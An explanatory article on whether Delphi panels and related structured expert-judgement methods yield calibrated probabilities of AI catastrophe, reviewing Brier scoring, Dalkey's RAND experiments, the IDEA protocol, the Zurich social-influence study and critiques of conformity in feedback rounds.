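# Do Delphi and other repeated expert consensus methods give calibrated estimates of AI risk?

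## What calibration is and how a Delphi panel works

The Delphi method is a procedure for collecting judgments from a group of experts. Each expert answers a set of questions in private, sees a summary of the group's answers, and then answers again, usually for two or three rounds in total. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed it around 1950. It is now used most in medicine, for such things as clinical guidelines, and in the last few years researchers have also used it to estimate probabilities of harm from artificial intelligence.

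In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put such questions to 272 experts. On average, the panel gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. We can round this estimate to 20% and ask what it would mean for it to be right.

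Waiting until late 2030 to see whether a catastrophe happens would be a weak test of the panel's 20% forecast. Suppose a sceptic had said 2%. If no catastrophe happens, the sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 98% and the panel gave it 80%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by only about 1.2 to 1. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence favours the panel by 10 to 1, but somebody who had said 90% would look better than the panel. Neither outcome contradicts a forecast of 20%. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, says in its guide to checking forecasts that a single probability is difficult to verify, so the checking has to cover a set of them.

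### Calibration, accuracy and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between the probabilities stated in a set of forecasts and how often the forecast events happen. About one in ten of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely happen, and about seven in ten of those called 70% likely. Calling the panel's 20% calibrated therefore means that, across many forecasts of that kind, about a fifth should come true. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, and expressly not as calibrated frequencies.

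Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for rain forecasts. For each question, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all *n* questions:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (The original formula, from Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it gives exactly twice the modern figure.) Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed, and this one works because, over many questions, forecasters do best by stating their real probabilities.

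A forecaster answers 10% to each of ten questions, and one of the ten events happens. Each of the nine non-events adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, the event adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and the average is 0.90 / 10 = 0.09. Other answers to the same questions would have scored as follows.

| Forecasts on the ten questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | 0.090 |
| 0% every time | 0.100 |
| 20% every time | 0.100 |
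| 60% for the event that happened, 5% for each of the others | 0.018 |

The forecaster who said 10% every time is perfectly calibrated on this set and of no use to anyone who wants to know which of the ten events to prepare for. All that forecaster needed was the base rate, the frequency with which events of this kind happen. The forecaster in the last row could tell the cases apart. Meteorologists call that ability resolution, and the Brier score splits neatly into the two qualities plus a remainder:

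Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which no forecaster can change. For the forecaster who always said 10%, the sum is 0 − 0 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09.

Forecasters also commonly show the opposite pattern, sorting events well but giving bad probabilities. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only 7% of the time when the forecasters had given it less than a 20% chance, and half the time when they had given it 80% or more. They could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. Similarly, a panel on AI might rank the risks correctly and still overstate every one of them. A reader could then use the ranking to decide which risk to work on first, but couldn't rely on the panel's estimates to tell whether a risk is 20% or 2%.

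### How a Delphi study runs

RAND's first Delphi study concerned nuclear war. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds they ranged from 167 to 360, which narrowed the disagreement from a hundredfold to roughly twofold. Nobody could check whether the true number lay in or near that range. The study, dated 1951, stayed secret for about ten years, and RAND published an abridged version in 1962. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) was the first description of the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and it gave the aim as "the most reliable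 opinion consensus of a group of experts".

Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967) named three features that distinguish the procedure from a committee meeting, each of which addresses a complaint about committees. The first is anonymity, because the person who talks most tends to sway a meeting, whether or not that person knows most. The second is controlled feedback, in which experts communicate only through summaries that the organisers prepare, which cuts out irrelevant talk. The third is a statistical group response, a computed figure such as the median, so nobody has to agree and a spread of opinion can remain at the end.

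A study begins with the choice of a panel. OTexts' *The Delphi method* recommends 5 to 20 people with varied expertise, though some AI panels are far larger. Organisers choose the members rather than sampling experts at random, and critics have long complained that a different panel may give a different answer. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) reports that Helmer preferred people with broad knowledge to "extreme specialists". Some studies then run a preliminary round in which the panellists suggest what to ask about.

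In the first estimation round, each expert gives an estimate, such as the probability of some event by 2030, with written reasons. The organisers then send the experts a summary, which usually shows the median, the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers) and the main arguments, without names. In the classic version, they ask anyone whose answer lies outside that range to justify it or reconsider, then circulate the justifications and collect counter-arguments. Each cycle in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own is called a feedback round. Asking for these justifications brings out reasons that the majority may have missed, but it also makes an unusual opinion more work to hold, because experts inside the range don't have to justify their answers further.

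The organisers also need a rule for stopping. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, or continue until the answers agree closely enough or stop changing. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* reports that more than 70% of studies run a set number of rounds rather than wait for consensus, even though people often describe Delphi as a consensus method. Setting a limit makes sense because more people drop out with every extra round, and some of those who remain may give in just to finish, which Khodyakov and colleagues call forced consensus.

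The last step is pooling, which combines the experts' estimates into one. Most studies give every expert equal weight and report a mean or a median, which can differ widely when a few people are much more worried than the rest. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 22% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%. The 21.5% in the AI study is a mean, so it may not be what a typical panel member believes. Organisers sometimes give more weight to experts who are more confident in their answers, but Khodyakov and colleagues cite evidence that this makes the result less accurate.

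### Agreement, stability and accuracy

Experts' answers in the final round can fall within a narrow range and still be wrong. Agreement is how close the answers are to one another, and stability is how little they change between rounds. Organisers can compute both as soon as the last questionnaire comes in, but they can measure accuracy only once the outcome is known.

A panel can be stable without agreeing. Half the experts may settle on 2% and the other half on 40%, and more rounds might not change anyone's estimate. Some organisers accept this as a legitimate result. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, a Delphi study on data privacy, stopped when a statistical test found no significant change between two successive rounds. It checked whether the experts agreed only after that, to avoid pushing them towards agreement. Whether a panel has agreed also depends on the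 measure used. When Khodyakov and colleagues compared five common types of consensus measure, the results ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none. A report that a panel "reached consensus" therefore means little unless readers know how consensus was defined and whether the organisers chose that definition before they saw the data.

Groups whose members agree more tend to be more accurate, but the link is weak. In trials with factual questions, Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found a correlation of only 0.26 between the spread of a group's answers and the error of its median, so agreement is a poor guide to accuracy on any one question. For questions nobody can check, Dalkey wrote that "all we can say is that opinions do converge during the exercise".

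Dalkey saw three causes of this convergence: social pressure, second thoughts about the problem, and information that experts get from each other through the feedback. He could not say how much each contributed. Second thoughts and new information can improve an estimate. Social pressure leads to herding, in which experts move towards the group's answer just because it is the group's answer. Anonymity weakens the pressure, since nobody loses face by disagreeing or changing their mind, but every panellist still sees from the feedback where the group stands.

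Anchoring is a different error, in which an expert stays too close to a number they have already seen, even without social pressure. An expert who anchors on the group median looks just like one who is herding, while an expert who anchors on their own first answer revises it too little, even when there are good arguments for changing it.

Suppose an expert says 2%, learns that the median is 15%, and changes her answer to 10%. She may have been persuaded by another panellist's argument about cyberattacks, not wanted to be the outlier, or had the 15% stuck in her mind. The organisers see the same two numbers in each case, and her written reasons help only if she knows and reports what moved her. The organisers can check whether revisions tend to move towards the correct answer only if they know that answer. Otherwise, they may be unable to tell whether the panel learned or just followed the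 group.

### Why AI risk is a hard case

Brier's colleagues forecast rain for six-hour periods. They learned the outcome the same day, could draw on long weather records, and could score dozens of forecasts in a season. People forecasting AI catastrophe have none of these advantages.

Calibration is slow to test if the events are rare, as people hope these are. In the ten-question table above, the forecaster who doubled the true rate and the one who ruled the event out both scored only a hundredth of a point worse than the calibrated forecaster. Adding questions helps less than one might expect. Suppose a panel gives each of fifty unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens. The chance of that result is 61% if the true figure is 1%, and still 22% if it is 3%. Fifty questions therefore barely distinguish two estimates that differ by a factor of three. AI risks are also related to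 one another, so fifty questions about them would provide less evidence than fifty unrelated ones.

Experts also have no base rate for AI catastrophes. A weather forecaster who knows nothing about tomorrow's clouds can still look up how often it rains in April and be roughly calibrated. No AI system has killed a million people, but capable AI has existed for only a few years, so that record is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk over the next five. Experts have to reason from comparisons with, say, earlier technologies, pandemics or arms races, and their choice of comparison can largely determine their estimate.

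Long horizons also give experts little chance to learn from their mistakes. A five-year forecast takes five years to score, and most people who answer questions about the end of the century will not live to see the outcome. Some questions will never have an answer. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who study whether language models can serve as panellists, point out in *Scalable Delphi* that many risk estimates are conditional. Such estimates give the probability that an attacker with certain abilities succeeds against a certain defence, and the result of any one attack is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. The 21.5% is conditional too, since the experts were to assume that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks. If governments or companies do add some, the forecast will not apply to what happens.

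Researchers disagree about how far to trust expert judgment. Dalkey held that feedback rounds improve a group's estimates more often than not. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and later critics have suspected that its rounds mostly produce conformity. Advocates of performance weighting would test the experts on questions whose answers the analyst knows, then give the most weight to those who did well. Others trust prediction markets more, where people bet on outcomes, or superforecasters, who are generalists with an exceptional record on short-range questions. Some doubt that a good track record or a good argument can settle a dispute about AI risk while the outcome is still decades away.

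## The case that feedback rounds improve estimates

The members of a panel together know at least as much as any one of them. Defenders of feedback rounds argue that a single round of private estimates leaves some of that knowledge unused. An expert who has misread the question may find out only on seeing that everyone else's answer is a hundred times smaller, and one who was guessing may be glad to defer to people who had evidence. Dalkey warned that a group also holds at least as much misinformation as any of its members, so the result depends heavily on how the organisers collect and combine the answers.

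Much of the gain in accuracy comes from pooling the first-round answers, before any feedback. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, because if the truth lies above the median, every answer below the median is further away, and vice versa. In Dalkey's data, the median's average error also kept falling as groups grew to 29 people, where his curve ends. A second round is worth running only if it improves on the first-round median.

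### Dalkey's experiments at RAND

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 and how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students were unlikely to know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the experimenters could check. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. In the standard version, a group answered twenty questions, saw the median and interquartile range of its answers, and answered again.

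Two students' first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of ten thousand. Feedback drew the answers closer together, and the median moved towards the truth more often than away from it. Dalkey tabulated 220 questions from eleven groups, and the median improved on 89, stayed the same on 80 and got worse on 51. No group had more losses than gains, and chance alone would produce a total this lopsided less than 1% of the time.

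This is the main experimental result in Delphi's favour, and it is modest. When the median moved, it moved the right way 64% of the time. On nearly a quarter of the questions, the first-round median was more accurate than the later one. Dalkey called the improvement "not particularly impressive". He pointed out that many of the first medians were already close to the truth, which left little room for improvement. The medians that started far off moved the most. If organisers could tell in advance which medians were already close, they could skip the second round where it was likely to make the estimate worse.

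The students might have improved even without seeing anyone else's answers, simply by thinking again. Dalkey checked this by asking two groups to answer twice with no feedback in between. The table shows the results, along with those of two other variations.

| What happened between the two sets of answers | Median improved | Unchanged | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous feedback (eleven groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
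| A day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Half an hour's wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Face-to-face discussion in small groups, after a feedback round | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Anonymous feedback, with students giving a range as well as a best guess | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Rethinking alone did not improve the answers. When the experimenters then showed the half-hour group its own median, nine answers improved and five got worse. In the group that had waited a day, six improved and six got worse. Forty questions are too few to settle the matter, but they give some evidence against the idea that second thoughts explain the gains.

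Dalkey also concluded that face-to-face discussion makes group estimates worse more often than not, but the evidence for this is thinner. In one experiment, two groups of five graduate students answered some questions by anonymous questionnaire and others by discussion. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussed answer on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the experiment in the table, discussion did about as much good as harm. In a study by Campbell, graduate students made short-term forecasts of sixteen economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of the indices, and groups that worked however they liked were more accurate on 2. Campbell then brought the groups together to talk. The Delphi groups made seven of nine forecasts worse, while the informal groups improved six of nine. Discussion may therefore hurt mainly when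 a group has already got most of the benefit from pooling its answers.

### The theory of errors

Students whose answers were further from the median were more likely to change them, and they made larger changes. This alone cannot explain the improvement in the median. Suppose five experts put the chance of some event at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40%, and each moves halfway to the median of 5%. Their answers become 3, 3.5, 5, 7.5 and 22.5%. They agree much more closely, but the median is still 5%. The median moves only if someone crosses it or the person in the middle changes their answer, and it improves on average only if such moves go towards the truth more often than away from it.

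Dalkey found a second influence on revision that could produce such moves. Among students whose first answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. Suppose the median is 5 and the true answer is 10. Students who answered 2.5 and 10 are both a factor of two from the median, but the first is wrong by a factor of four and the second is right. Based on Dalkey's data, the first student will tend to change their answer more. He compared the two influences to physical forces, a strong pull from the median and a much weaker one from the true answer.

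The weaker pull, toward the true answer, needs an explanation because nobody knew that answer. Dalkey thought that the first answers did not use all the information in the group and that feedback somehow brought out the rest, though he said his data could not show how. Plausibly, people have some sense of how good their own answers are. A student who simply guessed will readily change their answer on seeing that others disagree, while one who remembered a relevant fact has a reason to keep theirs.

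The groups behaved roughly as this reading predicts. Dalkey found that people who kept their first answer, whom he called holdouts, had been more accurate to begin with than those who changed it, whom he called swingers. If the swingers then move towards the group, its average shifts towards the holdouts, and so usually towards the truth. Later writers on Delphi call this account the theory of errors.

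Suppose the right figure is 10%, and the expert who gave it, D, knows the subject best of the five.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 5% | 11.6% |
| Second round | 6% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 20% | 8% | 10% |

D keeps the same estimate. A and B see that theirs are low and raise them above the old median, C also goes up somewhat, and E halves an estimate that was far too high. The median rises from 5% to 8%, which removes more than half of its error. Such a gain would be hard to detect from outcomes, though. If the panel did equally well on many questions of this kind, its average Brier score would fall only from 0.0925 to 0.0904, and distinguishing that difference from chance would take about 300 unrelated questions.

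Now suppose the right figure is 2%. The same revisions move the median from 5% to 8%, away from the truth, and B, the expert who gave way, had been right. The theory works only if people hold their ground because they know more, but some do so because they are stubborn. Dalkey's holdouts were more accurate than the swingers, but they also tended to sit near the median, where answers are usually better anyway, so their position may explain part of their accuracy. The holdouts also don't explain all of the gain. Between the first round and the second, the number of cases in which the whole group was closer to the truth than its holdouts rose from 94 to 125. Swingers could not have caused that just by drifting towards the group, so they must have contributed some knowledge of their own.

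Because the pull of the median was much stronger, the students' answers converged faster than they improved. For a given spread of answers, the median was further from the truth after feedback than before. Anyone who treats the narrow range of a final round as a margin of error will therefore be overconfident. Dalkey suggested weakening the median's pull by telling each expert only where their answer ranked in the group, which would give them no number to aim for.

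Asking for ranges may also help. In two experiments, Dalkey's students gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question. In one of these (the last row of the earlier table), the median improved ten times and got worse once. This was the best result of the series, but the experiment had no comparison group. When Dalkey combined the individual ranges, the spread was three times as wide as the spread of the best guesses. A panel that reports only how far its members' best guesses differ may therefore seem much more certain than its members are.

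### Later experiments and the value of reasons

Thirty years after Dalkey's report, Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Some compared it with statistical groups, in which people answer once without any contact and the organisers pool the results. Delphi did better in twelve of these studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. If Delphi and simple pooling were equally good, a result at least as favourable as twelve to two would occur less than 1% of the time. If Delphi and discussion were equally good, a result at least as favourable as five to one would occur about 11% of the time, so Delphi's advantage over discussion is less certain.

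A count of wins doesn't measure their size, and Dalkey's results suggest many may have been small. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so the benefit may come from having some sensible structure rather than Delphi's in particular. They also warned that the typical laboratory version differs so much from the original idea that it is hard to generalise about "Delphi". According to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, there were few validation studies, and their write-ups often omitted important details.

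Versions of Delphi differ in whether experts see each other's reasons or only their numbers. Seeing reasons could improve estimates because experts need them to judge whether the others are worth following, but Dalkey's tests didn't support this idea. In one test, students whose answers fell outside the interquartile range wrote down why, and the whole group read a summary before the third round. The group improved no more than a control group that saw only numbers. In another experiment that included reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse, but Dalkey had no control group, so he couldn't tell whether the reasons caused the decline.

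Researchers have since taken the opposite view. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues conclude from later work that feedback should include the reasoning behind the estimates if judgments are to improve and not merely converge. The two findings may be compatible. Specialists who have read different studies have more information to share than students guessing the number of telephones in Africa. Dalkey also noted that he had only ever fed back opinions, never hard information.

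### The IDEA protocol

Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea, Victoria Hemming and others in a group centred on the University of Melbourne built a version of Delphi around the exchange of reasons, called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first looks into the question alone and makes a private estimate. For a probability, they give the highest plausible figure, then the lowest, then a best guess. The best guess comes last because people who start with it tend to add and subtract only a little, which makes their range too narrow. For a quantity, such as a temperature, they also state how sure they are that the true value lies inside their range.

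A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates and leads a discussion, in person or online, where the experts explain their reasoning, share evidence and clarify what the question means. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, often with a simple average. Unlike in some forms of Delphi, the experts don't have to agree. They are less anonymous than in Delphi because they talk to each other directly, but nobody has to defend a final number in front of the group.

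The first large test was a forecasting tournament started in 2011 by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Five university-based teams forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events, such as whether the Taliban would begin official talks with the American or Afghan government by a given date. *The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro et al., 2012) describes the first year of the Melbourne groups, which had 6 to 10 members each. Among people who revised their forecasts, the second forecasts had Brier scores 23% better than the first. The groups in the United States beat a simple average of other forecasters by 10%, and the Australian groups beat it by 51%. These two figures are hard to compare because the Australians answered different questions, which the researchers had matched to the official ones.

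Hanea and colleagues analysed data from all four years, in which 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions in both rounds. Most of those who changed their minds moved towards what eventually happened. People who commented more, and who shared and read more sources, also had better Brier scores. This fits the view that exchanging reasons helps, but keen forecasters may be more accurate with or without discussion.

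People also gave narrower ranges after the discussion. Hanea and colleagues count this as a gain, but narrower ranges are better only if they still contain the truth as often as they should. In the same data, forecasters who gave narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated. How much people narrowed their ranges also had little to do with how active they were in the discussion, so Hanea and colleagues suspected that people had become more confident just from seeing the others' ranges.

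Discussion also makes the members' errors more alike, which is a drawback because pooling works best when errors are independent and cancel out. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examined this in the geopolitical forecasts. The loss of independence was fairly small, and the groups' accuracy improved enough to make up for it.

The second major test used people with some knowledge of the subject. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 participants, many of them marine scientists, to forecast fourteen measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including water temperature, coral bleaching and the number of starfish. The researchers scored only thirteen because the authorities changed how they counted the other one. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round,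 44 revised at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also improved.

These proportions look better than Dalkey's, but the changes were again small. The typical participant revised three of their thirteen best estimates, and about two-thirds of those revisions were improvements. On the error score that Hemming and colleagues used, where lower is better, the typical individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the typical group scored 0.032. Feedback and discussion lowered the typical group's score to 0.027. Pooling individual estimates therefore reduced error about twice as much as the second round did.

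The study also measured calibration directly, which is rare in tests of feedback. The researchers rescaled the participants' ranges so that each should contain the true value 80% of the time. The typical group's ranges contained it 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. The second figure is close to the 80% target, but with thirteen questions the improvement is only one more range that contained the true value, ten instead of nine.

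Some of the largest gains came from people discovering that they had misunderstood something. One participant had forecast that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish in each two-minute survey, and changed this to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. Correcting a misunderstanding like this is different from conforming to the group. Similar misunderstandings could easily arise on a panel on AI risk, since two experts may have different events in mind when they read the word "catastrophe".

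Neither the tournament nor the reef study had a control group that answered twice without feedback, and both research teams admit that the improvement might have come from asking people again. Dalkey's no-feedback groups make that less likely, but his students were guessing at almanac facts, whereas forecasters may get new information in the days or weeks between rounds, such as news about the Taliban or a new water temperature reading. Some of the tournament's 23% improvement may come from this information rather than from other members of the group.

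### From almanac questions to forecasts by experts

Dalkey's subjects were students answering almanac questions whose answers were already known, so it is reasonable to doubt that the method would also help experts forecast an event that has not happened. Dalkey argued that the students were in much the same position as an expert with an opinion, because they did not know the answer but knew other relevant things, and had no obvious way to get from those to the answer. He added that short-range predictions in other experiments had a similar spread to almanac answers and converged similarly after feedback, but he wanted more controlled tests to confirm this.

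Later evidence counters much of the objection. Campbell's economic indices, the tournament questions and the reef measurements all involved real forecasts, and feedback or discussion seems to have helped in each case. Students may also be a better substitute for experts than they appear, since neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy in the reef study. However, that finding is a problem for the theory of errors. It suggests that people are poor judges of how much they know, while the theory depends on better-informed participants recognising that they should keep their estimates. Dalkey had similarly found that the students who rated themselves most competent on a question were, as a subgroup, no more accurate than the whole group.

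How far ahead people forecast matters more than who they are. The tournament questions usually resolved within a year and the reef questions within months, and participants in both could find records and news reports to show each other. Feedback can move a group towards the right answer only if somebody in it has evidence about that answer. Experts have such evidence on some questions about AI. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the IDEA protocol to estimate how likely each step of an AI-assisted cyberattack is to succeed, and security specialists have seen many attacks.

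Dalkey divided the material that reaches decision-makers into knowledge, opinion and speculation, according to how much evidence supports it. His experiments dealt with opinion. He thought some of the results would also apply to speculation, but found it hard to say what use a decision-maker would have for "refined speculation". Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills a million people may count as speculation, because nobody has seen such an event.

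## The case that feedback rounds mainly produce conformity

Experts' answers nearly always move closer together during a Delphi study. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reported that in most cases a wide first-round spread shrank with every further round. Critics argue that answers would converge even if nobody learned anything, and that readers then mistake the narrower range for a sign of knowledge.

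### Convergence without learning

In the earlier example, five experts answered 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40%, and then each moved halfway to the median. The range of their answers halved, and the median stayed at 5%. Two more such rounds would bring all five answers to between 4.5% and 9.4%. A reader who saw only the last round would conclude that the experts more or less agreed, although none of them had heard any new facts.

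Suppose the right figure is 20%. The first-round range includes it, and so does the second-round range, which goes up to 22.5%. A third round lowers the highest answer to 13.75%, so the panel's range has narrowed until it no longer includes the right figure.

The result also depends on which summary the organisers show. If the experts see the mean of the first answers, 11.6%, and move halfway to it, the median rises.

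| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 5% | 11.6% |
| After everyone moves halfway to the median | 5% | 8.3% |
| After everyone moves halfway to the mean | 8.3% | 11.6% |

The organisers could therefore report a median of 5% or 8.3% from the same people with the same knowledge.

Defenders of feedback can point out that most people who revise their answers improve them, as they did in both large tests of the IDEA protocol. But the members of a group can improve while the group's answer gets worse. An identity called the diversity prediction theorem shows how:

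squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of the members − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean. The figures below, in squared percentage points, assume that the right figure is 20% and that the experts move halfway to the median.

| | Error of the mean | Average error of the members | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 71 | 282 | 211 |
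| Second round | 137 | 190 | 53 |

The average member is now closer to the truth, mostly because one expert came down from 40% to 22.5%. But the group's mean is further from it, because that expert's high answer had offset four low ones. Counting how many individuals improved therefore doesn't show whether feedback helps a panel. The reef study gives better evidence that it does, because six of the eight groups improved as well.

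### Shared errors

The benefit of pooling shrinks quickly if the experts tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each of *n* experts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. Then:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If experts' errors are independent, the variance of their average estimate is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of one expert's error and *n* is the number of experts. If the errors instead have a correlation *r* of 0.3, the average of 20 experts has a variance of 0.335σ², about the same as that of three independent experts. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below *r*σ². At this correlation, panels of 272 and one million are both equivalent to about 3.3 independent experts.

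Experts start with some shared error, since they have often read the same papers and may all be reasoning from the same historical comparison. Feedback adds another shared influence. This doesn't necessarily make the pooled answer worse. If everyone moves halfway to the group's mean, their errors become more correlated, but each person's error also tends to shrink, and the mean doesn't change. But readers can overestimate how much evidence the agreement provides, because twenty similar answers after a feedback round may be worth closer to three independent ones.

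### Panels that followed invented feedback

Experimenters can test how much the content of feedback matters by inventing it. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) did this, and their panellists moved towards the invented figures. In other experiments, with panels of officers, the organisers chose a target value in advance and manipulated the feedback statistics to produce it. They largely succeeded, and more so when they ran more rounds.

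These experiments show that a panel can converge on a number that isn't based on anyone's knowledge, and that whoever writes the summary has a great deal of power over the outcome. They don't prove that panellists give in to pressure, because someone who trusts the organisers has good reason to treat the group's median as evidence and would move towards a false median for the same reason.

Anonymity, which is meant to protect against conformity, does so only in part. In 1951, Solomon Asch found that people would give an obviously wrong answer after seeing that everyone else disagreed with them. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, describes how Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with some participants who could see each other and others who were anonymous. The anonymous participants conformed significantly less, but they still conformed.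 *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a laboratory test of a version of classic Delphi in which anonymous participants influenced each other substantially, even on questions of pure logic and though they learned very little about each other.

### The Zurich experiment

The critics' best-known experiment, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), used genuine feedback. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's mean for two of the questions, all twelve individual answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. The researchers paid them for accuracy, so nobody gained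 anything by agreeing.

Feedback greatly reduced the spread of the students' answers but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's answer. Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's answer by the geometric mean, which a few enormous guesses affect much less than they affect an ordinary average. Without feedback, neither the spread nor the error changed much. Feedback also left the true figure further from the middle of the group's answers. Compared with the groups that had no feedback, a range counted outwards from the middle had to take in about one more answer on each side to include the true figure. Students who saw other people's answers also became more confident relative to those who did not.

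The median first answer was too low on all six questions, and on three of them it was less than half the true figure. Because most of the group was wrong in the same direction, adding another hundred students would probably not have helped, and neither would an accurate report of what the group thought.

The group's error did fall slightly with feedback, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the accidental effect of a few students' huge guesses, which pulled the mean far above the truth. For the population density of Switzerland, for example, the mean first guess was 2,644 people per square kilometre, and the true figure was 184. Students who saw this inflated mean raised answers that were mostly too low, and so came closer to the truth. A Delphi panel that saw a median would not have had this accidental benefit.

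Other researchers have disputed the finding that the group gained nothing. Each form of feedback was tested in only 24 cases of a group answering a question, and Becker's simulations with the Zurich data suggest that this was too few to detect a realistic improvement. Farrell reanalysed the data and found that the individual students did become more accurate. This follows from the diversity prediction theorem, because their answers had converged and the group's error had not grown. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes the Zurich result as surprising, given earlier work by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which people who received statistics or arguments became more accurate than people who received no feedback.

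The Zurich experiment is therefore weak evidence that feedback doesn't help a group, but stronger evidence that agreement and confidence grow faster than accuracy, since those effects were large enough to show clearly even in a small sample. Lorenz and colleagues add that the harm was less severe on easier questions and among people who were more confident of their answers.

### Sackman's and Woudenberg's reviews

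Sackman judged about 150 Delphi studies by the standards psychologists apply to tests and questionnaires. He called their results "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". In many cases he could find no difference between the opinions of experts and lay people. He also complained that organisers chose their experts without a method others could repeat, asked vague questions, and accepted snap judgments on complicated matters. For distant risks, his most serious objection was that a panel's accuracy remains suspect until somebody compares its answers with outcomes.

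Sackman's report is a critique of method and contains no experiment on conformity. He did not systematically compare Delphi with other methods, and he described his view that most Delphi results are unreliable as "suggested, but not proven". He also asked whether organisers should publish the first-round answers with their full spread. This would be an easy improvement, and it would let readers see how much of the final agreement existed before anyone saw feedback.

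In reply, Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty (2021), in *‘More of an art than a science’?*, point out that Sackman wrote only about ten years after the method became public, when studies were fewer and perhaps worse. But they also report that the experts furthest from the mean after the first round tend to move the most, as the critics would expect. They cite Linstone and Turoff, the editors of a standard handbook on Delphi, who warn that a "tyranny of the majority" can overwhelm a panellist who has more insight than the rest.

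Woudenberg's *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) concluded more directly that panels reach consensus mainly through pressure to conform, which the statistical feedback passes on to every member. His review of Delphi's use for quantitative estimates also found no evidence that it was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. Rowe and Wright later counted twelve studies to two in Delphi's favour, which answers his claim about accuracy, at least where the alternative is simple pooling. Their count is less of an answer to his claim about conformity, because comparing final accuracy can't show why the answers converged.

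### Experts who leave between rounds

A panel's estimates can converge because someone drops out, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the expert who said 40% doesn't return the second questionnaire and the other four repeat their first answers. The final report would then show a range of 9 percentage points instead of 39, a median of 3.5% instead of 5%, and a mean of 4.5% instead of 11.6%.

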